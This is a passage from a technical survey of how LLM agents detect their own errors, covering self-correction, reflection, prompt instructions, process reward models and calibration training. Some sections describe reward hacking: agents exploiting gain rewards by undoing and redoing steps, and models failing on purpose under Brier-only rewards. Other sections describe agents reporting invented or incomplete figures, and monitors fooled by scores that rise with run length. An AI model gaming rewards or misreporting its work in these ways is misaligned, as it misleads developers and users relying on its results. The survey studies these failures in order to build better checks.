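Most of these methods would probably have missed the error in the sales run, where a query returned 1,000 of 2,000 orders without an error message. Reflexion would not have started, because the agent received no signal that the attempt had failed. With Self-Refine, the model would have found that the report agreed with the data in its context. AUQ would have taken effect only if the round row count had made the agent doubtful. CRITIC could have caught the error by running a different database query, but not by repeating the original one.

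Having the agent make a prediction could also have caught the error, but there is little evidence on how well this works. The closest experiment tested the Estimate-Verify-Update procedure, in which agents didn't make true forecasts.

### Why a second look can make answers worse

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) raised the main objection to designs like Self-Refine in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They studied intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside feedback. On reasoning problems, models struggled to correct themselves this way and sometimes did worse after revising.

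It can fall because a second look also puts correct answers at risk. Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right, and a second look fixes 20% of the wrong ones but spoils 10% of the right ones. The fixes add 4 percentage points and the spoiled answers cost 8, so accuracy falls to 76%. In general:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × r

where a is the starting accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers that the model fixes, and r is the share of right answers that it spoils. At 80% accuracy, f has to be more than four times r for the second look to help. At 95%, it has to be more than 19 times r. This is a particular problem for checks on every step, since most steps in a run are usually correct.

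Papers such as *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) soon disputed the objection. One way to turn fewer right answers into wrong ones is to require evidence from the critic. The critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells the model not to assume that the answer is right or wrong, to flag an error only if it can identify a specific mistake, and not to write a new answer.

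Reflexion avoids the objection by waiting for outside feedback that an attempt has failed, but its reported gains combine the effects of reflecting and trying again. Qiao, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness*, found that Reflexion raised GPT-4o's success rate in ALFWorld, the household simulation, from 76% to 85%, with up to five attempts allowed at each task. Four extra attempts without reflection would have produced about the same gain if each had an 11% chance of success. We can't tell how much the reflection contributed without a comparison in which the agent gets the same number of attempts but no useful notes.

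Reflexion may also be less useful when tools fail. Kaynar and colleagues cite Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* (2026), in which a Reflexion agent was less robust than a plain one when tasks were reworded and tools also failed. An agent can also start again only if the environment can be reset, which rules out tasks that involve sending payments or emails.

### Errors that appear to be someone else's

More recent work suggests that models can recognize many of their own errors but don't treat them as something to correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compared errors in a model's own output with errors from outside. On one set of math problems, the outside errors triggered nearly three times as many correction markers, such as "wait" and "but". Adding "Wait" after a model's own error prompted it to correct itself.

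Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether the label on a statement makes the difference. They inserted a false statement into a model's written reasoning, for example that 5 × 16 = 96, and kept only the tasks in which the model carried on without correcting it. They then told the model to audit its reasoning and name any wrong result. In some conditions they first repeated the statement, word for word, as a user message, a tool result or a note from the system's memory. A judge model decided whether the reply explicitly identified the statement as wrong. These are the results on math problems for four of the nine models, with 30 problems each:

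| Model | Only in its own reasoning | Also from the user | Also from a tool | Also from memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |

At least one label produced a statistically significant increase in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject. Repetition explains little of this, since repeating the statement inside Qwen's own reasoning raised the rate only from 17% to 23%. Setting the statement apart with brackets or tags, without attributing it to a new speaker, raised the rate to between 33% and 40%, so part of the effect comes from giving the model a separate piece of text to respond to.

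Final answers did not clearly improve, though. Qwen's final answer was right in 77% of cases without the relabeling and 80% with the memory label. Llama's accuracy fell from 70% to 57%, which could be chance. The models often reworked the problem and reached the right answer without mentioning the false statement. Relabeling would therefore help a person reading the run find errors more than it would help the agent finish its task.

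A developer would also have to know which statement to relabel, or else relabel all of them. The main experiments used only false statements, so they don't measure how often a model would reject a true one.

General warnings did much worse than relabeling. Telling Qwen that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate from 17% to 3%, and telling it that its arithmetic might be wrong lowered the rate to zero. Asking it to restate and verify each intermediate result raised the rate to 23%.

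Chen and colleagues also ran the older designs on the same kind of problem. Self-Refine lowered Qwen's rate from 30% to 7% but raised GPT-4o's from 32% to 63%. With Reflexion, Qwen's rate was 47% and GPT-4o's was 50%. The GPT-4o figures come from only about 18 problems. These scores don't count silent corrections, so they understate how useful the methods are for getting the right answer.

Some reasoning models don't need the relabeling. DeepSeek-R1 named the false statement in all 57 of its trials, including those where the statement appeared only in the model's own reasoning. Qwen3-30B, also in reasoning mode, named it only 53% of the time without relabeling.

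Instructions could also easily override the models' skepticism toward outside statements. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false statement from memory in 3% of cases, but in 70% when it was told to treat the memory as true and not verify it. Telling an agent to trust its notes may therefore remove a check it would otherwise make.

### Reflection triggered by low confidence

AUQ is meant to avoid wasting checks on steps that are already right. It works as follows:

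1. With each proposed action, the agent states its confidence from 0 to 1 and explains its doubts. Both stay in its history.
2. If the confidence is at least 0.85, the default threshold, the agent takes the action.
3. If it is lower, the scaffold quotes the doubts back to the model and asks it to reconsider. The model produces three alternatives in parallel, with up to three rounds of critique for each.
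4. The scaffold scores each distinct action by adding the confidences of the alternatives that propose it and dividing by three. The agent takes the action with the highest score.
5. If that score is still below the threshold and the agent has been working from only its last few steps, the scaffold restores the full history and repeats the reflection.

For example, suppose two alternatives are to open the fridge, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.8, and one is to go to the sink, with a confidence of 0.9. Opening the fridge wins by 0.50 to 0.30, because agreement between alternatives can outweigh a single more confident answer.

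Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Their main comparison used 140 tasks each from ALFWorld and WebShop, the simulated shopping site:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No checking | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Agent checks every action | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Reflexion, third attempt | 67.9% | 30.7% |
| Majority vote of six samples at every step | 69.5% | 37.1% |
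| AUQ, doubts kept in history but no reflection | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| AUQ, reflection but no doubts kept | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| AUQ, complete | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Reflecting only when in doubt did better than checking every action, but the comparison isn't quite fair because AUQ also generates several alternatives. Majority voting is a better comparison because it also samples repeatedly, but AUQ's lead over it in ALFWorld is only about seven tasks out of 140, which could be chance.

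AUQ's reflection appears to have repaired about 20 of the unchecked agent's 51 failures (39%) and spoiled 5 of its 89 successes (6%). The paper gives these rates as 14.3% of failures and 3.6% of successes, but both figures must be shares of all 140 tasks. Adding 14.3 to the unchecked agent's 63.6% success rate and subtracting 3.6 gives exactly AUQ's 74.3%. The balance of repaired to spoiled runs is well above the break-even point, although some of these tasks may have changed outcome by chance.

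Reflection raised the agent's confidence more in many failed runs than in successful ones. Successful runs often started with high confidence, but reflection could also make the model more confident in a bad plan. A rise in confidence after reflection is therefore poor evidence that the agent has solved the problem.

AUQ also depends on the agent doubting itself at the right moment. ALFWorld is a favorable test because failure there is easy to recognize. Even without AUQ, the agent's confidence at the last step had an AUROC of 0.91. In Li and colleagues' web research tasks, the average AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway through. An agent that accepts half a table as complete may remain confident throughout, and AUQ would then never trigger a reflection.

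Qiao and colleagues trained the model itself to signal when it should rethink an action or look up advice. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B completed 84% of ALFWorld tasks in one attempt, close to the 85% that GPT-4o reached with Reflexion and up to five attempts. The training also used examples of correct actions, so the gain doesn't come only from learning when to reflect.

### Instructions to check, be honest or find bugs

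Changing a prompt is much easier than building a loop, and several of the studies covered earlier tried it. Kraishan added one line to the prompts of Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without extended reasoning, asking the agent to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it had expected. Agents noticed 60.6% of wrong values without the line and 59.6% with it. They didn't raise more false alarms with it either, so the line doesn't seem to have made them more suspicious. The experiment covered one wording and one model family, so other instructions might work better.

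The instruction referred to an expectation that the agent had never written down. An agent that reads a share price of $120 without having predicted anything can easily decide that it expected $120.

By contrast, a warning that the tool might be wrong helped most models in the older calculator experiment by Sun and colleagues. Kraishan suggests the warning helped because those models were judging a single output, while the agents had to notice an anomaly in the middle of a plan. Another difference is that the calculator problems contained everything the models needed to work out the answer themselves.

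Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report when data was unavailable and never to invent a value that they hadn't obtained from a tool. False answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of faulted runs, and correct answers barely changed (45.6% to 44.9%). The benefit depended on the type of fault:

| Fault | False answers without the instruction | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission denied | 15% | 6% |
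| Login required | 13% | 7% |
| Network error | 14% | 10% |
| Partial data | 38% | 40% |

The instruction covers what the agent should do after a permission error, when it is clear that the data is missing. But if the agent gets only half the rows and treats them as the full set, it can follow the instruction perfectly and still give a false answer, because every number it used came from a tool.

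Instructions can also change how a reviewer judges finished work. Kaddour and colleagues asked reviewers of completed patches to search for bugs before estimating the chance of success. In the table, each pair of figures gives the result for an ordinary review and then for a bug search:

| Reviewer | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Average drop in confidence, good patches | Average drop, bad patches |
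| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 | 8 points | 16 points |

GPT's calibration improved only because its estimates were lower overall. They had averaged 73%, but only 35% of the patches worked, so lowering every estimate by about 12 points brought the average closer to the truth and reduced the calibration error by the same amount, 0.12. The reviewer was no better at telling good patches from bad ones, because its confidence in both fell almost equally. A developer with records of past reviews could instead use them to correct the ordinary estimates. When Kaddour and colleagues did this with a standard statistical method, the calibration error fell to 0.01.

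Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for bad patches than for good ones, which suggests that the search found real problems. With only 100 tasks, though, the difference was not statistically significant for either model. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line patch an 85% chance of success because it looked sensible. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that another function would still leave the new field out of the output, and the patch did fail. The bug search cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary review.

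### Why the same instruction helps in one case and not another

An instruction to check seems to help most when the agent already has evidence of the problem but isn't using it. For example, a permission error is visible to the agent, and a reviewer looking for bugs can read the rest of the code. When a result is wrong but plausible, the agent often has nothing in its context that contradicts it, and an instruction to check doesn't add that evidence.

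Evidence in the context isn't always enough for an agent to check itself well. GPT-5.2-Codex could read the same kind of code as the other reviewers, but the bug search didn't improve its ranking of patches. Some of the wrong values in Kraishan's study, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity, also conflicted with facts the agent had.

The check can also be too hard for the model, as it was when Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck a running total at every turn. All the numbers were in view, but over 100 turns, a model that recomputes the total each time has to process 5,050 numbers instead of 100. A check should be easier than the original work, and where possible a program should do it, as one did in Serval's task by supplying the true count.

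### A weak and a stronger check for one call

A weak check for the query in the sales run would be the instruction "After each tool call, make sure the result is complete and correct." The agent has 1,000 well-formed amounts and no error message, so it would probably answer that the result looks fine.

A stronger check obtains a second number before the agent uses the first:

1. Before fetching the amounts, the agent asks the database how many third-quarter orders there are. The answer is a single row containing the number 2,000, so the row limit can't cut it short.
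2. The agent fetches the amounts.
3. The scaffold counts the rows it received and compares the count with 2,000. Ordinary code does this, so the agent can't skip it or explain the difference away.
4. If the counts differ, the scaffold keeps the result in the history and adds a new message: "The query returned 1,000 of 2,000 rows. Do not total them. Ask the database for the sum."
5. If the agent can't get a complete result, it reports that the data is incomplete and leaves the sales figure out.

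The new message in step 4 follows the format that worked best for Woo and colleagues. To avoid that format's security risk, the scaffold should write the message from the two counts instead of copying text from the tool.

This check takes only one short query, but it catches only missing or extra rows. If the agent has used the wrong dates for the quarter, both queries contain the same mistake and the counts agree. To catch that mistake, the agent would need a count that doesn't depend on its dates, such as the order count in the finance team's quarterly summary.

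When no second source exists, the agent can write down the range it expects before making the call. If the previous quarter had 1,900 orders, it might expect 1,700 to 2,200, and a result of 1,000 would justify a closer look. A range is weaker evidence than a count because sales may really have fallen, so the scaffold should have the agent investigate the result rather than reject it.

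## Models that score progress at each step

A developer can train a separate model to score each step of a run instead of asking the agent for its confidence. Researchers call this a process reward model. An outcome reward model scores only the finished run. Step scores can help a developer choose the best of several runs, guide a search over possible actions, or train the agent. But two process reward models may measure different things, even if both give scores from 0 to 1.

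### Value, gain and correctness

A step score can have at least three meanings:

- Value is the chance of success from the present state. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, define it as the probability that the run will succeed if the same agent continues it. This is the success estimate under another name.
- Gain is the change in value since the previous step.
- Correctness is whether the step itself was right.

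In a hypothetical run, an agent has to fix a bug and starts with a 0.50 chance of success. It fixes the bug, accidentally undoes the fix, and then restores it.

| Step | Action | Value | Gain | Is the step correct? | Is everything so far correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Finds the faulty line | 0.60 | +0.10 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Corrects the line | 0.90 | +0.30 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Misreads a test and restores the faulty line | 0.60 | −0.30 | No | No |
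| 4 | Corrects the line again | 0.90 | +0.30 | Yes | No |

The gains add up to 0.40, the total rise from 0.50 to 0.90. If a developer rewarded only the positive gains, the agent would receive 0.70 and could get more by repeating steps 3 and 4.

The last column follows a convention from math, described in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), that every step after an error is also wrong. This makes sense for a proof whose later lines depend on a false one, but here it marks step 4 as wrong even though that step repaired the damage. Agents can often undo a mistake. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web agent that opens the wrong page and then presses the back button.

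A correct step can also lower the value. If an agent looks for a file in the most likely folder and learns that the file doesn't exist, the search was sensible but the task now looks harder. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that correctness concerns past steps while value concerns future success, and that the two could be unrelated. It describes a math scorer that rates correctness and value separately, which worked better than one that rates only value.

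Gain also doesn't measure how much work the agent has done. If the values are true probabilities, the agent's expected gain is zero, because of the martingale property. An agent that completes many routine steps as expected therefore earns almost no gain.

### Where the training labels come from

People can label the steps by hand. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a shortcut from research on math, in which the annotator marks only the first error. All earlier steps count as correct and all later ones as incorrect. In an agent's run, this shortcut would mislabel every successful repair as incorrect, because repairs come after the first error.

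The usual automatic method is to let a model finish the task many times from the same step. Each attempt is a rollout. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives two ways to turn N rollouts, of which K succeed, into a label:

- soft label = K / N
- hard label = 1 if K is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that the soft label is a noisy estimate of the true chance of success. With eight rollouts and a true value of 0.60, the label's standard error is 0.17, more than half the size of the drop at step 3 of the bug-fixing run. Hard labels lose more information. With 16 rollouts, a state with a 10% chance of success gets a label of 1 about 81% of the time. Every state in the bug-fixing run would almost certainly get a 1, so the labels wouldn't show that the agent had undone its work.

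The labels also depend on the model that completes the task. *SCAN* (2025) explains that this model makes its own mistakes, so it can fail even when it continues from a good step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) notes that rollouts estimate the potential for future success, so a scorer trained on them is in effect a value model, even if its developer wanted it to judge correctness.

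Rollouts take a lot of compute for long runs. Labeling the first 49 steps of a 50-step run with 16 rollouts per step would take about 19,600 more agent steps if every rollout also ended at step 50. A binary search for the first error can cut the number of positions tested from 49 to about six, but it relies on the run staying wrong after the error.

Rollouts are impossible for some tasks. Every rollout from step 20 must start with the environment exactly as it was at step 20, and a developer can't restore that state after the agent has sent an email or a payment. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives such irreversible actions as one reason process reward models are hard to build for agents. A simulated environment avoids the problem if its responses are close enough to those of the real one.

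Temporal-difference learning needs no extra rollouts from each step. The scorer learns from the differences between its own successive scores and from the final outcome. Let q_t be its current score after step t. The temporal-difference error is

δ_t = r_t + γq_t − q_{t−1}

where r_t is the reward at step t, which is zero until the run ends, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Xi and colleagues add up the errors from later steps, with a weight that shrinks by a factor of λ at each step. With no discount (γ = 1), the training target is

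target_t = q_t + λ(q_{t+1} − q_t) + λ²(q_{t+2} − q_{t+1}) + …

The outcome, 1 for success or 0 for failure, takes the place of the last score. Suppose an untrained scorer gives the bug-fixing run 0.60 after step 2 and 0.40 after step 3, and the run then succeeds at step 4. With λ = 0.95, the value that Xi and colleagues use, the target for step 2 is

0.60 + 0.95 × (0.40 − 0.60) + 0.95² × (1 − 0.40) = 0.95

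The target for step 3 is 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.97, so the step that undid the fix gets a slightly higher target than the step that made it. The scorer can't identify the bad step from one run. It has to learn from many runs that such steps lead to failure more often.

A smaller λ makes the target depend less on the outcome and more on the scorer's own predictions. With λ = 0.5, the target for step 2 would be 0.65. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that estimates based on the outcomes of complete runs are very noisy for long tasks, while a scorer that learns from its own predictions can spread its errors.

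### AgentPRM

In November 2025, Xi and colleagues used this method to train AgentPRM, a scorer for agents. They call the chance of success after an action its promise, and the change in promise since the previous action its progress. If e_t is the scorer's error after step t, meaning its score minus the target, training minimizes

loss = ½e_t² + β(e_t − e_{t−1})²

with β set to 1. The model still produces only one score per step. The second term penalizes errors that change between steps, which would distort the gain. A scorer that is 0.10 too high at two successive steps pays nothing under this term, but one that is 0.10 too high and then 0.10 too low does.

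The formula attributes all change in value to the agent's actions because it assumes the environment responds predictably. In a real tool environment, the gain also reflects good or bad news in the tool's response, as in the search for the missing file.

The researchers tested AgentPRM on WebShop (the simulated shopping site), BabyAI (where an agent moves through a grid and handles objects) and TextCraft (where it crafts Minecraft items). They used beam search, which tries several next actions, scores them and continues only from the best ones. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B when the search kept eight runs at a time and tried eight candidate actions for each. The BabyAI figures are average rewards out of 100, and the others are success rates.

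| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent trained on expert runs, no scorer | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Search with an outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search with a value-only scorer | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search with AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The value-only scorer lacked the progress term, but it also got its labels differently from AgentPRM. Still, the term seems to help, because when the researchers removed only that term from AgentPRM, performance fell with every search method they tried. With the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, AgentPRM led the value-only scorer by 2 to 6 points.

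Temporal-difference labels also did better than rollout labels. On WebShop, rollouts used 1.9 times as many tokens, and the resulting scorer reached 70.5%, compared with 76.0% for temporal-difference labels. However, the rollout method used hard labels and started from one run per task, while the temporal-difference method learned from 16 runs per task. Rollouts might have done as well with soft labels and more varied runs.

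The tasks were short, limited to 6 actions on WebShop and 20 on the others. In a 100-step run with λ = 0.95, the final outcome would get less than 1% of the weight in the first step's target, so early scores would depend almost entirely on the scorer's own later predictions.

### Scores from two versions of one model

In June 2026, Oh and colleagues proposed a way to score steps without training a scorer. Most language models go through reinforcement learning late in their development, which makes actions that earn rewards more likely. The method compares the probability of an action under the trained model, π, with its probability under a reference model from before that training, π_ref:

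A(s, a) = β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

Here s is the run so far, a is the next token, and β is a constant that reflects how strongly the training kept the model close to the reference. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the reference gives it 0.10, the score is β log 3, or about 1.1β. If the probabilities are swapped, the score is about −1.1β. The researchers call this score the progress advantage. It measures how much better an action is than the trained model's average action in the same state, so it doesn't include the effect of chance in the tool's response.

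The paper proves that the formula is exact if training reached its best possible result, but acknowledges that this is hard to check for public models. The score also reflects whatever the developer rewarded during training, which may differ from what the user wants.

To test the method, they generated eight runs per task and chose the one with the highest score. These are the success rates for Qwen3.5-9B:

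| Benchmark | Average of the eight runs | Run chosen by progress advantage | One run, always taking the most likely output | At least one of eight succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BFCL v4 (tool calling) | 38.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 48.0% |
| WebShop | 26.4% | 42.0% | 21.0% | 49.0% |
| AgentDojo (general tool tasks) | 89.0% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| τ²-bench (airline customer service) | 64.8% | 72.0% | 60.0% | 78.0% |

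The method was very effective on WebShop, but on BFCL and AgentDojo a single run with the most likely output did as well or better with a fraction of the compute. The same was true for Gemma4-4B. Averaged over the four benchmarks, progress advantage raised success over a random choice by 5.7 points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. None of three scorers trained on other data beat a random choice by more than about half a point.

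The same scores predicted which finished runs had succeeded, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.87 for four models on airline tasks and 0.66 to 0.72 on retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to judge the same runs, did worse for three of the four models on airline tasks but much better for three of the four on retail tasks, at 0.85 to 0.90. Each model attempted each task only once, so some of this accuracy may come from recognizing easy tasks. The researchers chose the best way of combining token scores for each use, which favors their method. They report that a single fixed choice still beat the other methods.

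The score's accuracy also depends on the reference model. Developers rarely release the version from just before reinforcement learning, so the researchers usually had to substitute an earlier one. To measure the effect of this substitution, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Using the score to choose among 128 runs per puzzle found a successful run for all 64 puzzles with the true reference, but did only 4.1 points better than a random pick with the substitute. Anyone who has access to a model only through a company's interface may be unable to use the method, because it needs token probabilities from both versions.

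### A scorer that runs its own code

All the scorers described so far judge a run from its text, so they may miss a wrong result that looks normal. Qiu, Du and colleagues documented this in data analysis in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (April 2026). In one run, an agent wrote code to draw a 5.5 km risk zone on a deforestation map. The code ran without an exception and saved the image, but the zone wasn't in it. An existing process reward model marked the step as correct.

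Existing scorers also made the opposite mistake. When an agent guessed a column name, got an error and corrected the name, they tended to give the wrong guess a very low score, even in runs that reached the right answer. A search guided by those scores would abandon such runs too early.

Qiu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter scorer, DataPRM, to handle both cases. For each step, it reads the run, writes code to inspect the data or the intermediate results, and reads the output. It can repeat this several times and can ask other models about documents and images. It then gives one of three scores:

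- 1 for a correct step
- 0.5 for an error that the agent can correct from the feedback it receives
- 0 for an error that sends the run to a dead end

A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, labeled most of the training steps, guided by examples that people had checked. Its labels matched those of human experts in 86 of the 100 cases compared.

The researchers then had each scorer choose among 16 runs by Qwen3-235B. On DABStep, a set of data analysis tasks, accuracy was as follows:

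| Method of choosing | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a scorer trained on math | 29.1% |
| GenPRM-32B, a general scorer | 34.2% |
| Most common answer | 38.0% |
| Trained scorer that only reads | 38.9% |
| Trained scorer that runs code, with scores of 0 or 1 only | 39.8% |
| DataPRM, which also gives half credit | 40.9% |

Running code added only about one point here, and half credit added another, although Qiu and colleagues conclude that interaction with the environment is critical. DataPRM's large lead over the general scorers seems to come mostly from training on data analysis. It beat taking the most common answer by 2.9 points. On 78 tasks from ScienceAgentBench, it chose a successful run 20 times, compared with 18 for the most common answer, a difference that could be chance.

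These scores measure how well the method chooses among runs, not how many silent errors it catches, so it could help more with silent errors than the scores indicate. In the sales run, DataPRM could in principle count the orders in the database and find that half were missing, which no scorer limited to the text could do. It needs access to the data, though, and each check used about three times as many tokens as a GenPRM check. A developer should give such a scorer a separate copy of the environment so that its checks can't change the agent's work.

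### Predicting the outcome of coding runs early

In September 2026, Yao and colleagues tested whether a judge model can predict how a coding run will end from its first part. The judge compares several unfinished runs on the same task and writes a checklist of what separates the better ones, such as whether the agent reproduced the bug or tested its edit. It draws on lessons from past runs where its scores had been misleading. Each run's score is a weighted average of its marks:

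score = Σ w_k r_k / Σ w_k

where r_k is the mark for item k on the checklist and w_k is its weight.

The researchers used the scores to guide a search on SWE-bench Verified. Every 20 steps, the scaffold generated eight continuations of the most promising runs, scored them and dropped those that had fallen behind. After a set number of steps, the agent finished the best run. These are the success rates over 500 tasks:

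| Method | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random run | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| Best method that scores eight finished runs | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| Early scores, 20 steps | 64.8% | 68.6% |
| Early scores, 60 steps | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| At least one of eight independent runs succeeds | 76.2% | 78.6% |

With Nemotron, the 20-step search used 15% as many tokens as the best method that scored finished runs. Part of the improvement may come from the search itself, because it can build on good partial runs, while the other method only chose among eight independent finished runs.

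Many of the later scores weren't early predictions either, because by step 40 Qwen had submitted at least one candidate on 402 of the 500 tasks. At step 20, on the tasks where no candidate had finished, early scoring did better than the best finished-run method with Nemotron (62.9% against 61.1%) but worse with Qwen (63.7% against 64.8%).

Yao and colleagues also checked whether the scores could track a single run. They took one Nemotron run for each of the 500 tasks and scored each run every 10 steps, without comparing it with other runs. The average score rose from 0.43 at step 10 to 0.85 at step 100, although the runs' outcomes were the same throughout. About 59% of Nemotron's runs succeed, so the scores were probably too low at first and far too high later.

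The researchers also measured cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the score assigned to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would give 0.69. The scores' cross-entropy started at 0.76 and ended at 3.51, so it was never better than always answering 50%. A run that scores 0.97 and then fails has a −log p of about 3.5.

The scores can still rank runs at the same step. If every run at step 60 scores 0.20 too high, the order doesn't change. But if one run's score rises from 0.45 at step 20 to 0.70 at step 60, the increase may reflect only the run's length. A monitor that flags a run only when its score falls could miss a failing run, because the added length can keep the score up.

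In a related experiment, the researchers used such checklists to train Qwen 3.5 9B, with GPT-5.6 Luna scoring the first 40 steps of each run. When two attempts at the same task had different results, the scores at the same step ranked the better one higher in only 60.9% of pairs. The stated confidence of untrained models did about as well in Hathidara's depth-matched comparison.

Predicting success very early in a run is harder because the run contains little relevant evidence by then. In a sample of 500 runs by Qwen 3.5 9B, the agent's first edit came at a median of step 22, and its first test of an edit at a median of step 28. The share of the right files that the agent had opened predicted success with an AUROC of at most 0.61, since an agent can open the right file and still write the wrong fix.

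Prediction may be easier for coding than for web research. Yao and colleagues observed that coding agents often correct small missteps but rarely abandon a wrong theory of the bug's cause, whereas the web research agents that Li and colleagues studied often changed direction.

### Progress that goes backward

*Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces LOOM, a benchmark that directly tests for scores that rise merely because time passes. It contains 300 recordings, mostly of robots handling objects, and measures progress as the share of the work done rather than the probability of success. A completed action earns full credit, a failed attempt to grasp an object temporarily earns half credit, and knocking over a stacked block cancels the credit for placing it.

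The researchers ran each scorer on the recordings forward and in reverse, and compared its scores with the reference for the same frames. A scorer that tracks elapsed time instead of the state of the task should do well only forward. Scores from VLAC-CUT, an existing scorer, had a correlation with the reference of 0.84 forward and −0.10 in reverse. For NimCritic, which Xu and colleagues trained on recordings that included setbacks and recoveries, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.86.

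The current state isn't always enough to measure progress. If a robot has to press a button eight times, the scene looks the same after the second press and the sixth. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five scorers on tasks like this and found average errors of 16 to 31 points on a 100-point scale, even for models that used the whole history. When the scorers were told the current subtask and how much progress came before it, the errors fell by 77% to 82%. When each scorer had to rely on its own estimate of the earlier progress, the reduction ranged from 7% to 70%.

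## Training agents to state confidence that predicts the outcome

A developer can train the agent itself to state better probabilities instead of building a separate scorer. An agent that gets more reward for exaggerating will learn to exaggerate, so the reward has to be highest, on average, when the agent states the true probability. Statisticians call such a reward a proper scoring rule.

### Why an honest number earns the most

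The usual choice is the Brier reward, 1 − (c − Y)². Here c is the stated confidence, and Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is p, the agent earns 1 − (1 − c)² with probability p and 1 − c² otherwise:

expected reward = p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)[1 − c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The stated number affects only the last term, which costs nothing when c equals p and lowers the reward otherwise. For an agent with a 0.4 chance of success:

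| Stated confidence | Reward if it succeeds | Reward if it fails | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

A small change to the formula can remove this property. Under the reward 1 − |c − Y|, the same agent would average 0.52 by saying 0.4 and 0.60 by saying 0, so it would learn to say 0. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a penalty of this form to protect calibration, but it would push a model's stated confidence toward 0 or 1.

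### Why the reward must also pay for success

Under the Brier reward, an agent that always states its true chance of success, p, earns 1 − p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.76 at p = 0.4. An agent that fails on purpose and states a confidence of 0 earns 1 every time. Models do learn this strategy. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), models trained only on the Brier score or on log loss, another proper scoring rule, ended with accuracy near zero.

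*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds a point for a correct answer, making the reward Y − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and c is the stated confidence. An agent that honestly reports its chance of success, p, earns p² on average, so a better chance of success always earns more. The paper proves that adding this point encourages both accuracy and honest confidence with the Brier score, but not with log loss, whose penalties have no upper limit. With log loss and the same one-point bonus, a model with less than about a 65% chance of being right would earn more by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence.

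*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula differently, by averaging the reward over many confidence thresholds. Each threshold represents a hypothetical user who wants an answer only if the model's confidence is above it.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer HotpotQA questions from the given text, without tools. Some questions lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. Compared with training on correctness alone, the new reward cut expected calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, and accuracy barely changed (63.0% against 62.1%). On six other datasets the error was 0.21, which is still large but well below the 0.46 from training on correctness alone. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to analyze its uncertainty before giving a number lowered its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

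### Confidence in the current answer

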